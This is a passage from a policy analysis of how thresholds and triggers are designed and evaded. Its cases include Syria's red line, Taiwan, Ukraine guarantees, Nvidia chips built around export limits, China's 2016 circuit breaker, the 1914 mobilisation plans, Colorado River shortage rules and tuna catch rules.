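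Syrian forces began with small chemical attacks. In June 2013 the White House said that they had used chemical weapons several times, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people, and promised the rebels more support. On 21 August rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit the suburbs of Damascus, killing 1,429 people by the American government's count. On 31 August Obama announced that he had decided on air strikes but would ask Congress first, and it soon became clear that he might lose the vote.

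Russia then offered an alternative to air strikes. Under an agreement of 14 September, Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, and by June 2014 it had shipped out the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes it had declared. Air strikes could hardly have destroyed as much. But Syria had not declared everything, and it used sarin again in April 2017. Three days later President Trump, who had drawn no red line of his own, fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase.

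Obama's threat failed to prevent the attack. It did help to remove most of the weapons, but only once American ships were in position and a strike looked likely. Obama also suffered much of the political damage of breaking an exact promise, without the deterrent value of having made one. In one survey experiment about American nuclear threats against North Korea, people disapproved of a president who backed down from an explicit threat but not from an ambiguous one. Obama's threat was ambiguous, but people still disapproved when he backed down, perhaps because "red line" sounds exact and few remembered how loosely he had defined it.

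### Taiwan

Taiwan is the longest-running case of deliberate ambiguity. The United States ended its defence treaty with the island at the start of 1980, after recognising the government in Beijing. Congress replaced the treaty with the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which provides for selling Taiwan defensive weapons and treats any attempt to settle its future by force as a matter of "grave concern". The president and Congress are to decide on the appropriate action if there is a threat, so the law names a condition but leaves the response open. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* describes Taiwan as a "quasi-ally" with no formal American commitment to its defence.

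President George W. Bush both reassured Taiwan and warned it. In April 2001 he said that the United States would do whatever it took to help Taiwan defend itself. In December 2003, when Taiwan's president was planning a referendum that Beijing saw as a step towards independence, Bush publicly criticised him while standing beside China's premier. An unconditional guarantee would have made that warning much less effective.

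President Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that the United States would defend Taiwan, and each time his officials said the policy had not changed. Trump has gone back to refusing to answer. When asked in November 2025 whether he would order American forces to defend the island, he said people would find out if it happened. His national security strategy of December 2025 made deterring a war over Taiwan a priority, but slightly weakened the wording on one-sided changes to the status quo, from opposing them to saying that the United States "does not support" them.

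China has not invaded, which fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that crossing 130 kilometres of sea against a defended coast is very hard. The other half of the theory fits less well. If Taiwan acted as though nobody would come to its aid, we would expect it to arm heavily, but for most of the 2010s it spent only about 2 percent of GDP on defence. It has raised spending since, and in 2025, when many Taiwanese had begun to doubt American help, its president promised to reach 5 percent by 2030.

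Supporters of a firm guarantee add that if the United States abandoned Taiwan, its other allies would lose faith in it. A study by Michael Hunzeker and Mark Christopher, reviewed in Small Wars Journal (2026), complicates this argument. They find that allies judge the United States mainly by whether they expect it to perform reliably, and less by its general reputation. If so, a vague policy towards Taiwan need not worry Japan, as long as Japan can see the forces meant to defend it.

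### Guarantees for Ukraine

Ukraine has reason to distrust vague promises. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they promised to respect Ukraine's borders and to consult if questions arose about their commitments. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to send Ukraine weapons when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 or when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

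In 2025, negotiators discussed guarantees for Ukraine "like Article 5". Such guarantees are weaker than they sound, because NATO's Article 5 lets each ally choose its response. A 28-point American draft peace plan that became public in November 2025 was more specific. If Russia invaded again, it would face a coordinated military response and the return of all sanctions. Ukraine would lose the guarantee if it invaded Russia, or if it fired a missile at Moscow or St Petersburg "without cause".

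The second condition guards against a reckless ally, as Benson's theory recommends, but applying it depends on knowing who did what. In late December 2025, Russia accused Ukraine of sending drones to attack one of President Putin's residences, which Ukraine denied. Under a clause like this, a false accusation could give a reluctant guarantor an excuse to stay out. The draft left the monitoring to a council that Trump would chair.

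On 6 January 2026 a coalition of mostly European countries met in Paris and said it was ready to make binding commitments to help Ukraine if Russia attacked again after a ceasefire. The help could include military force, intelligence, supplies, diplomacy or new sanctions, which left the choice of response as open as Article 5 does. Britain and France also signed a declaration of intent with Ukraine to station troops there once the fighting stopped, and the coalition expected the United States to lead ceasefire monitoring.

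The following month the Financial Times reported a timetable that Ukrainian, European and American officials had worked out for a Russian violation:

- Within 24 hours there would be a diplomatic warning, and Ukraine's army would do what was needed to stop the violation.
- If the fighting continued, forces from the coalition would step in.
- If it grew into a wider attack, a coordinated Western response involving American forces would begin 72 hours after the first breach.

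This is far more exact about time than any NATO treaty, but it is much less automatic than it looks. Somebody has to decide whether a violation has happened and when it has become a wider attack, and along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres there will be stray shells and disputed drones every week. Each government would still have to order its own forces to fight, and the British prime minister had already promised Parliament a vote before any troops went to Ukraine. By February 2026 the parties had agreed on a procedure for deciding quickly, which depended on a ceasefire, but they had not accepted a duty to go to war.

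The planned force has the weakness Reiter and Poast describe. A few thousand British and French soldiers, stationed well behind the front, could not stop a Russian army of several hundred thousand and might not even be in its way. Russia has nevertheless rejected any Western troops in Ukraine and said they would be legitimate targets, which suggests it thinks they would have some effect.

A 72-hour deadline could be more useful for the parts of the response that put no soldiers at risk. Governments could approve sanctions, money and deliveries of stored weapons before the ceasefire begins, and let them take effect on the third day after a violation unless a majority of the guarantors voted to stop them. Russia would then know exactly which measures would soon follow a violation, but not whether anyone would fight.

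## Keeping actors from exploiting a known threshold

An exact trigger is easier to enforce than a vague one, but also easier to avoid, because everyone knows where the threshold is. People and governments can stop just short of it, rush to act before anyone reaches it, or change the measurement.

### Salami tactics

Strategists call the first method *salami tactics*, a term usually traced to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader who removed his rivals slice by slice in the 1940s. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, compares it to a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then starts to wade. Each step is so much like the last that the parents never find a good moment to object.

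Suppose a defender would lose 50 by fighting and each slice of territory is worth 10. The defender won't fight over any single slice, so an opponent who takes ten of them one at a time gains 100 without a war. Fighting over the first slice would make sense if it saved the other nine, but the defender can't be sure the opponent wants them.

In slides published by NSI (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman defines a *fait accompli* as taking a limited gain without permission, in the hope that the other side will give way instead of escalating. His data cover 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, but since then they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war.

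The US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* counts 65 of these limited seizures since 1945. Its main example is Crimea in 2014, where Russia took 10,000 square miles and two million people with one Ukrainian casualty. According to War on the Rocks, Altman found that states gained territory more successfully this way than by making threats. But attackers sometimes misjudge how much the defender will tolerate, and Altman traces many of the wars since 1945 to such mistakes.

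Attackers look for gaps in a red line, such as an act that the defender forgot to forbid or cannot verify. In June 1948 the Soviet Union wanted to force the Western allies out of Berlin without attacking their troops, so it closed the roads, railways and canals into the city. The allies found a gap of their own by flying in supplies, which the Soviet Union could stop only by shooting at the aircraft. It reopened the routes in May 1949.

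### Chips built to fit the rule

A company can use the same method on a regulation. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls exports, restricted sales to China of the chips that developers use to train AI models. The restriction applied only to chips that reached both a processing score of 4,800 and an *interconnect* speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The processing score is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Interconnect speed is the rate at which chips exchange data. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so slow connections slow it down.

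Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, had warned that $400 million of quarterly sales to China were at risk, according to Fortune (2023). One month after the rule came out, it confirmed that it was offering China a new chip, the A800 (Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls*, 2022). The A800 matched the restricted A100 except that its interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" (Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*). It later modified its more powerful H100 in the same way to make the H800.

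The government took a year to respond. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), announced on 17 October 2023, it explained that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It dropped the interconnect limit and restricted any data-centre chip that met either of two conditions:

- a processing score of 4,800 or more
- a score of 1,600 or more and a *performance density* of 5.92 or more, where density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres

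The second condition stops buyers from replacing one big chip with several small ones. If a designer splits a chip that scores 5,100 into three that each score 1,700 and measure 250 square millimetres, each has a density (score divided by area) of 6.8 and needs a licence. An old chip with the same score of 1,700 but an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of only 2.1, so exporters can sell it freely.

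The rule also covered some weaker data-centre chips, those with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify the government before sending these chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just below these lower limits too. The figures in the table are approximate and based on Nvidia's specifications.

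| Chip | Processing score | Interconnect (GB per second) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

Nvidia did not break the law, and the rules did limit it to selling China weaker chips. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H800's processing score. But the year's delay gave Chinese companies time to buy H800s, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of them.

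### The chip limits since 2025

Political decisions have since changed the limits more than engineering has. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, and in July it said it would grant one. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, officials consider applications for much stronger chips case by case if the chips score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These include Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the H20's score. The published conditions limit a chip's shipments to China to half the quantity sold to American customers and require independent testing in the United States before export. In November 2026 The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the export agency had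 pressed staff to speed up approvals.

Chinese companies could also get around the limits by renting the chips in foreign data centres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out this gap in its explanation of the 2023 rule, but the government closed much of it only on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese-owned companies computing power above a combined score of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s. The limit also applies to "linked data centers", which share work over a network.

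On the day the rule took effect, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves these customers (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026). This is ordinary legal advice and may help a company comply, but separation could also let one customer rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected sites.

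### China's stock-market circuit breaker

A threshold can also make people act sooner than they otherwise would. On 1 January 2016 China introduced a *circuit breaker*, a rule that stops trading when share prices fall or rise too far. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5 percent from the previous day's close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 percent, the market would close for the day.

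On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5 percent early in the afternoon and trading stopped. Within about seven minutes of reopening, the index was down 7 percent. On Thursday 7 January the index hit both limits again, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. That evening the regulator suspended the circuit breaker, which had been in force for four trading days.

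A rule that closes the market when an index falls to a set limit was meant to give investors time to calm down, but it also gives an investor who may need to sell today a reason to do so before the closure. If selling immediately means accepting a price 1 percent lower, and being unable to sell until tomorrow would cost 4 percent, the investor should sell once the chance of a closure exceeds 25 percent. Those sales push the index closer to the limit, which raises the chance of a closure and gives other investors a reason to sell. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

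*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how a rule that halts trading when prices fall to a set limit can push prices toward that limit, even if every investor is rational. In the paper's model, two groups disagree about a share's prospects, and the optimists borrow to buy more of it. Nobody can trade during a halt, so the optimists can't risk being in debt when one begins. They have to sell to the pessimists, at a price the pessimists will accept. Because everyone can foresee this, the price starts to fall, and to swing more widely, before it reaches the limit.

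A draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) concluded that a circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach the price that triggers it. The published version adds that trading surges near the limit, and its evidence from real markets supports the model's predictions. Circuit breakers can still leave investors better off if enough of the trading they stop is irrational speculation.

The evidence from China supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied individual shares, which also have daily price limits. By one measure, the pull of a share's upper limit was six times as strong when the index came within 3 percentage points of the circuit breaker,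 but this result comes from a small group of shares. Investors also had other reasons to sell in the week of the halts, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

The gap between the two limits probably made matters worse. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent and again at 13 percent, and they close for the day at 20 percent. The 7 percent limit halted trading four times in March 2020, but the index never reached the 13 percent limit. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when prices become too volatile instead of when they reach a set level. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect.

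A deadline can cause the same rush. When companies asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for more time before its chip rules took effect, the bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. In 2023 it planned to give 30 days' notice, but within a week the government told Nvidia the new limits applied to its chips immediately. An AI developer that expected a capability rule next year might likewise release a model early. The rule would discourage this if it also covered models already on the market.

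### Forecasts written to meet a target

If a forecast triggers the response, officials can avoid the response by changing only the forecast. The American deficit limits of the 1980s gave officials a reason to do this. In January 1989, President Reagan's last budget forecast a deficit of about $93 billion for the 1990 fiscal year, when the limit was $100 billion. A year later, President Bush's budget forecast about $63 billion for 1991, when the limit was $64 billion. The actual deficit was more than twice the forecast for 1990 and more than four times the forecast for 1991.

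Part of the gap has explanations other than dishonesty. The recession and the savings and loan rescue cost far more than most people expected, and both budgets assumed that Congress would adopt the president's proposals. But two forecasts just under the limit, followed by two enormous overruns, suggest that officials adjusted their forecasts to meet the limit.

Congress also moved spending between years. In 1989 it moved a military payday from October to September, which put about $3 billion into the fiscal year that was ending. The law no longer checked that year's deficit, so Congress could make the new year's deficit look smaller without saving any money.

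The economists Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger found a similar pattern in the euro area in 2013. Governments whose deficits were above the legal limit of 3 percent of GDP systematically forecast rapid improvements that did not happen. In the worst case, Greece, the government forecast in spring 2009 that the deficit would be 3.7 percent that year. A new government raised the estimate to about 12.5 percent in October, and the final figure was above 15 percent.

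Frankel and Schreger also found less bias in euro countries where independent institutions supplied the budget forecasts. These institutions have less to gain from a convenient forecast, though they can still be wrong.

### Defences and what they cost

Several indicators make a threshold harder to avoid if any one of them can trigger the response, as with the bank capital ratios. The 2022 chip rule applied only to chips that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering just one. But each added indicator makes a rule harder to follow. One company complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that others would give up legitimate sales to be safe. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the bureau had to issue guidance in May 2026 confirming that a 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad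 still applied.

Salami tactics work less well if the rule adds small acts together. The chip rules have always added up the scores of all the chips on one circuit board. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with a rule that let buyers in many countries each import chips with a combined score of up to 26.9 million a year under a simplified procedure (*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing*). That was enough for about 1,700 H100s, however many shipments they came in. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A running total requires records from every seller and a way to tell whether two buyers are the same company. It is also slow, because officials can't act until the total passes the limit.

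A general rule against avoidance covers tricks that nobody anticipated. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. The ban on splitting closes the gap, but it makes the depositor's motive part of the offence. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for taxes reviewed a sample of seizures made for this reason and found that 91 percent involved legally earned money. A general rule would have made it hard for Nvidia to know whether it could sell the A800. The company had plainly designed the chip to avoid the restriction, but it had done so by removing a feature the government was worried about.

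A technical body with the power to change the threshold could have restricted the A800 within weeks instead of a year. The Biden administration's 2025 rule included an adjustable threshold for AI models, measured in computing power, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Companies would find it harder to plan, though, since a product could become illegal to export while they were still developing it. If officials announced each change in advance, buyers would rush to order before it took effect. A body that can tighten a limit quickly can usually loosen it quickly too, so it would need some protection from political pressure.

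Unannounced checks help when the tested party can prepare for the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect official emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. An AI regulator could test a model through ordinary customer accounts, so that the company couldn't substitute a more cautious version. Results from surprise checks are harder to compare because conditions vary, and a company will dispute a bad result more readily than one from a standard test. Regulators may therefore have to repeat the check before acting.

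The last defence is to put a zone of uncertainty around the threshold, which limits deliberate ambiguity to a narrow range instead of the whole policy. The 2023 chip rule did this for the weaker chips that needed notification. Officials had 25 days to decide whether an exporter could ship them without a full licence, and CSET noted that nobody knew what standard they would apply. Mondaq described a "gray zone" for chips that stayed under the limit but defeated the purpose of the rule. Exporters had to wait nearly a month for an uncertain answer, even for harmless sales. Nvidia still got around the rule by designing the H20 to score 2,368, just below the zone's limit of 2,400, but this meant giving up half of the performance that the main limit of 4,800 would have allowed.

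## Providing for a threat that differs from the one expected

Even a trigger that is hard to avoid can set off the wrong response if the crisis differs from the one its designers planned for. In 1914 the armies of Europe had detailed plans, but for a different war from the one their governments were arguing about.

### The mobilisation plans of 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary, backed by Germany, threatened Serbia, which Russia and its ally France supported. Each army had a plan for *mobilisation*, which meant calling up reservists and taking them to the frontier by train on a fixed timetable.

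Germany's Schlieffen Plan sent most of the army west to defeat France before Russia, which mobilised more slowly, was ready to fight. The political scientist Jack Snyder, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan*, says the plan assumed that a war with either country would be a war with both. Russian mobilisation was therefore a trigger for a German attack on France. Each day of Russian preparation also shortened Germany's head start, and on 28 July 1914 the chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, warned that the position was getting worse daily.

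Germany had no other plan ready because in 1913 its general staff had stopped updating its plan for sending most of the army against Russia. On 1 August 1914, a misleading report from London suggested that France might stay neutral, and Kaiser Wilhelm II told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The report proved false within hours, so Moltke did not have to redirect the army.

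Russia had a similar problem. Its foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted to put pressure on Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. But the generals had prepared only for war against both and warned that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a full one later. The tsar approved full mobilisation on 29 July, reduced it to a partial one that evening, and ordered full mobilisation again the next day. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later, then invaded Belgium, which had no part in the dispute over Serbia.

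### Whether the plans or the leaders caused the war

The historian Barbara Tuchman wrote in 1962 that the leaders of 1914 tried to back away but military schedules dragged them forward. Marc Trachtenberg accepts part of this claim in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914?* (2017). At 3 a.m. on 30 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. Britain was offering to help arrange one, but Russia's full mobilisation cut this effort short.

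But the chancellor had changed course only after learning of Russia's partial mobilisation. Trachtenberg therefore argues that the military measures started the negotiations as well as ending them. Russia also tried to hide its early preparations, which suggests that its leaders knew they could provoke Germany.

Other historians put more weight on what the leaders wanted. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one against Serbia, because it expected that Russia would later be too strong to fight. On this view, the order in which the armies mobilised hardly matters. Herwig, in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, also concludes that small groups of men in each capital chose war deliberately.

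Levy, a political scientist, takes a position in between. He thinks the alliances and the leaders' interests had already made war likely by the time of the assassination, but that the leaders still had some room for manoeuvre, which shrank as the crisis went on. Sagan's *1914 Revisited* (1986) agrees that the plans for rapid attack left little time for diplomacy, but traces those plans to the alliances. Russia, for example, had to attack early to relieve France, which a more cautious plan would have left exposed.

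The dispute may never end. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, quote the historian Paul Kennedy's remark that the war offers enough data to support any theory. But whoever is right, a German government that wanted to fight only Russia had no plan for doing so. A second plan would have required yearly work by the general staff, but it would have given the government another choice.

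### The Colorado River's shortage rules

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states, as well as farms and cities in Mexico. In 2007, after eight years of drought, the federal government and the states agreed on automatic cuts for Arizona, California and Nevada, the three downstream states. The indicator is the level of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam. Each August, officials forecast the lake's level for 1 January, and the forecast determines the next year's cuts.

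The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2008) cuts water deliveries to the lower basin states when Lake Mead falls to 1,075, 1,050 and 1,025 feet above sea level. Arizona takes nearly all of the cuts and California takes none. In 2019, with the drought continuing, the states added further cuts, including California's first.

Mexico joined through Minute 323, a 2017 agreement under the two countries' 1944 water treaty. It ties cuts in Mexico's share to the same lake levels. Additional cuts took effect once the American states had adopted theirs. The table gives the yearly cuts in thousands of acre-feet. An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres, and the three states and Mexico normally receive 9 million acre-feet a year.

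| Forecast level of Lake Mead (feet) | American cut, 2007 rules | American cut with 2019 additions | Mexico's cut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,075 to 1,090 | 0 | 200 | 41 | 241 |
| 1,050 to 1,075 | 333 | 533 | 80 | 613 |
| 1,045 to 1,050 | 417 | 617 | 104 | 721 |
| 1,025 to 1,045 | 417 | 867–1,017 | 146–171 | 1,013–1,188 |
| Below 1,025 | 500 | 1,100 | 275 | 1,375 |

Officials declared the first shortage on the Colorado River on 16 August 2021, when they forecast a Lake Mead level of about 1,066 feet. For 2022, Arizona lost 512,000 acre-feet, or 18 percent of its share, while Nevada lost 21,000 and Mexico 80,000. The trigger worked as written, and farmers and cities had known for years how much they would lose in a shortage.

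Ten months later, the cuts were clearly far too small. In June 2022 the head of the bureau told the Senate that users would have to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet in 2023 to protect the reservoirs. The largest automatic cut was only 1.375 million. The designers had tested the 2007 rules mainly against river flows like those of the previous century, but since 2000 the flow has been about a fifth lower. Below 1,025 feet the rules provided for no further cuts, only yearly consultations on what else to do.

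### How officials adjusted the level

The immediate danger in 2022 was upstream at Lake Powell, where the water was falling toward the level at which Glen Canyon Dam could no longer generate electricity. In May the Interior Department held back 480,000 acre-feet that it would otherwise have released to Lake Mead. The 2007 rules allowed departures in "extraordinary circumstances", which could include emergencies and anything unforeseen that arose from operating experience.

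Holding the water back lowered Lake Mead, so officials calculated the next year's cuts as if the water had arrived. They forecast a level of 1,040.78 feet but based the cuts on 1,047.61 feet. The adjustment reduced the total cut from 1,013,000 acre-feet to 721,000 and spared California a cut of 200,000 acre-feet, which would have been its first.

There was a fair argument for this, since the water still existed and the downstream states would otherwise have lost supplies because of a decision to protect a dam upstream. But the adjustment reduced the cuts in the same summer that the bureau was asking for much larger ones. The clause set out when officials could depart from the rules but not what they should do instead.

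The states missed the bureau's August deadline for a plan. In May 2023, after a wet winter had eased the pressure, the three downstream states offered to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, mostly in return for federal money.

### What replaces the rules after 2026

The 2007 rules and Minute 323 both cover operations only through 2026. The states had several years to negotiate a replacement, but Myskow (2026) reported in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* that their talks were still deadlocked in June 2026, during the river's worst water year on record. The Interior Department (2026) reported that by August, lakes Powell and Mead together held less water than at any time since Powell began filling in 1963. In 2007, by contrast, the river's reservoirs were just over half full, and all seven states had agreed on what to recommend.

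The Interior Department imposed its own plan on 21 August 2026. It cuts deliveries to the three downstream states by 1.25 million acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028, more than the largest American cut under the old schedule. ABC News' *Federal government orders steep Colorado River water cuts* (2026) gives the proposed split as 760,000 for Arizona, 440,000 for California and 50,000 for Nevada. Arizona's cut is 48 percent larger than before and equals about 27 percent of its supply, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026). The department can order further cuts, and in July it suggested that these states could lose up to 3 million acre-feet a year.

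Mexico also agreed to take less water under a deal signed on 2 September (Hager 2026, *U.S. and Mexico sign new deal for sharing Colorado River water*). The deal runs through 2028 (Wallace 2026, *US, Mexico agree to share CO River shortages*).

The department will now write a new operating plan every two years within a ten-year framework, rather than setting rules for decades. Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, describes this as dividing the dispute into smaller ones without settling it. Short plans are less likely to remain in force after their assumptions stop holding. But a farmer can no longer look up what a given lake level will mean in five years, and making that possible was one of the main purposes of the 2007 rules.

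### Fishing quotas set by a tested rule

International fisheries bodies have developed the most thorough way of dealing with this problem. They use a *harvest control rule*, a formula that turns the latest data into a catch limit. Nobody can count the fish in an ocean, so scientists look for a rule that works tolerably well even if they are wrong about the stock.

A simple rule, with invented numbers, might let boats catch 10 percent of the fish each year while the stock is at least 40 percent of its unfished size, and nothing if it is below 10 percent. Between those levels, the rate rises in a straight line. If B is the stock as a percentage of its unfished size, then

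catch rate = 10% × (B − 10)/(40 − 10).

A stock at 25 percent of its unfished size would therefore have a catch rate of 5 percent. This formula has no sudden jump to dispute, unlike the Colorado's steps.

Before governments adopt a rule for setting catches, scientists test candidate rules by simulation, a process called *management strategy evaluation*. They build many models of the fish stock that all fit past data but differ in what nobody knows, such as how many young fish survive. In each simulated year, the computer produces imperfect survey data, the rule sets a catch from those data alone, and the computer removes that catch from the simulated stock. After several simulated decades, scientists compare the rules by catch, stability and risk of collapse.

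A simplified example shows why the range of tests matters. In it, a fish stock starts at 100,000 tonnes and grows by either 8 or 2 percent a year before fishing. This table shows how much is left after 20 years.

| Rule | Stock grows 8% a year | Stock grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed catch of 5,000 tonnes | 237,000 tonnes | 27,000 tonnes |
| Catch 5% of the stock, with an accurate survey | 181,000 tonnes | 54,000 tonnes |
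| Catch 5% of the stock, with a survey that reads 30% too high | 135,000 tonnes | 40,000 tonnes |

Anyone who tested only the fast-growing stock would think all three rules were safe. With the slow-growing stock, the fixed catch does the most damage, and even an accurate 5 percent rule takes too much. The designers would then try a rule that lowers the catch rate as the stock shrinks.

### Southern bluefin tuna

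By about 2010, heavy fishing had reduced southern bluefin, a valuable tuna, to roughly 5 percent of its unfished breeding capacity. The commission that manages it, whose members include Australia, Japan and Indonesia, adopted a tested rule for setting catch limits in 2011. The members wanted a 70 percent chance of rebuilding the stock to 20 percent of its unfished level by 2035. The rule sets limits for three years at a time and caps each change at 3,000 tonnes, so that fleets can plan.

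| Year | Catch limit (tonnes) | Estimated breeding capacity, compared with an unfished stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 9,449 | About 5% |
| 2014 | 12,449 | 9% |
| 2017 | 14,647 | 13% |
| 2020 | 17,647 | 20% |
| 2023 | 17,647 | 23% |

The limit rose again, to 20,647 tonnes, for 2024 to 2026. The stock reached the target about 15 years early while the permitted catch roughly doubled. The rule doesn't account for all of the recovery, because the commission had already cut catches before adopting it and had begun tracking fish from boat to market. But the rule probably made lower catches easier to accept, since every member could see that the limit would rise if the stock recovered.

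The commission had chosen an earlier rule in 2005, but reviews the next year indicated that boats had caught far more than they reported over two decades. Scientists had fitted every simulated stock to the underreported catches, so all the simulations shared the same error, and using a wide range of them offered little protection. The tests no longer showed how the rule would perform, and the commission shelved it.

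The present system handles such surprises with an *exceptional-circumstances* clause. Every year scientists check whether new observations fall within the range the simulations covered, whether the data needed for the rule are still available, and whether catches have exceeded the limit. If something falls outside the tested range, they judge how serious it is and advise the commission to keep the catch limit, change it or rebuild the rule.

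Suppose the simulations predicted that a survey of young fish would give a reading between 0.6 and 1.8, and the actual reading is 0.3. The clause would apply even if the formula still allowed a large catch. Scientists would only have to show that nobody had tested the rule in these conditions, not that the stock was collapsing. The Colorado rules had no equivalent check, although a few years of low flows could have shown that the river was outside the range the rules' designers expected.

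### Why a costly exit can preserve a deal

An escape clause can also help when a government understands the situation but finds the rule too burdensome to keep following. B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explained why in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments that sign a trade deal don't know how strongly their own industries will later demand protection. If their only choices are to comply fully or break the deal, they will break it in a bad enough year. An escape clause lets them suspend their obligations for a while, accept a penalty and then resume compliance.

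In a simplified example, continuing the deal is worth 15 to a government. In 70 percent of years it would gain nothing by raising tariffs, in 20 percent it would gain 5, and in 10 percent it would gain 20. Without an escape clause, it breaks the deal the first time the gain is 20, so the deal lasts ten years on average. If the government loses 8 by using the clause, it does so only when the gain is 20, and the deal survives. If it loses only 3, it uses the clause in 30 percent of years, and its partners get much less from the deal. If it would lose more than 15, it loses less by breaking the deal.

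The penalty for using the clause should therefore be heavy enough to discourage routine use but lighter than the consequences of leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner add that such a clause makes governments more willing to sign. Their argument rests on a mathematical model, but some evidence supports it. *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), by Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt, found that countries with domestic laws allowing anti-dumping duties, a common way to depart from agreed tariffs, were more likely to join the World Trade Organization and accept tighter limits on their tariffs. Countries that already favoured trade may also have been more likely to pass such laws, which makes the laws' effect hard to isolate.

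The American steel tariffs of 2002 show how the threat of retaliation can limit the use of an emergency clause. In March 2002 President George W. Bush used the emergency clause in world trade rules to impose tariffs of up to 30 percent, which he planned to keep for three years. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and the European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods. Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003, after 21 months, and the wider trade agreement survived.

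### Comparing the ways out

| Provision | When it applies | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit at a price | When a party chooses to pay | A party under pressure can leave temporarily | Someone must collect the price, and a rich party may pay it easily |
| Sunset date | On a fixed date | An outdated rule cannot continue by default | The date may fall in the middle of a crisis |
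| Scheduled review | On a fixed date | The parties can learn from experience | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Emergency suspension | When someone finds that an emergency exists | It can deal with a threat nobody foresaw | The suspension may last too long |

The Colorado rules had three of these and still fell short. The bureau completed the required review in December 2020, only 18 months before it asked for the emergency savings, and the review did not change the rules. The sunset date forced a new decision, but at a time when every state had a great deal to lose. A review works better if it comes well before the sunset date and if a cautious default takes effect when the parties fail to agree. The default for the river could have been a cut that grew each year until the states produced a plan.

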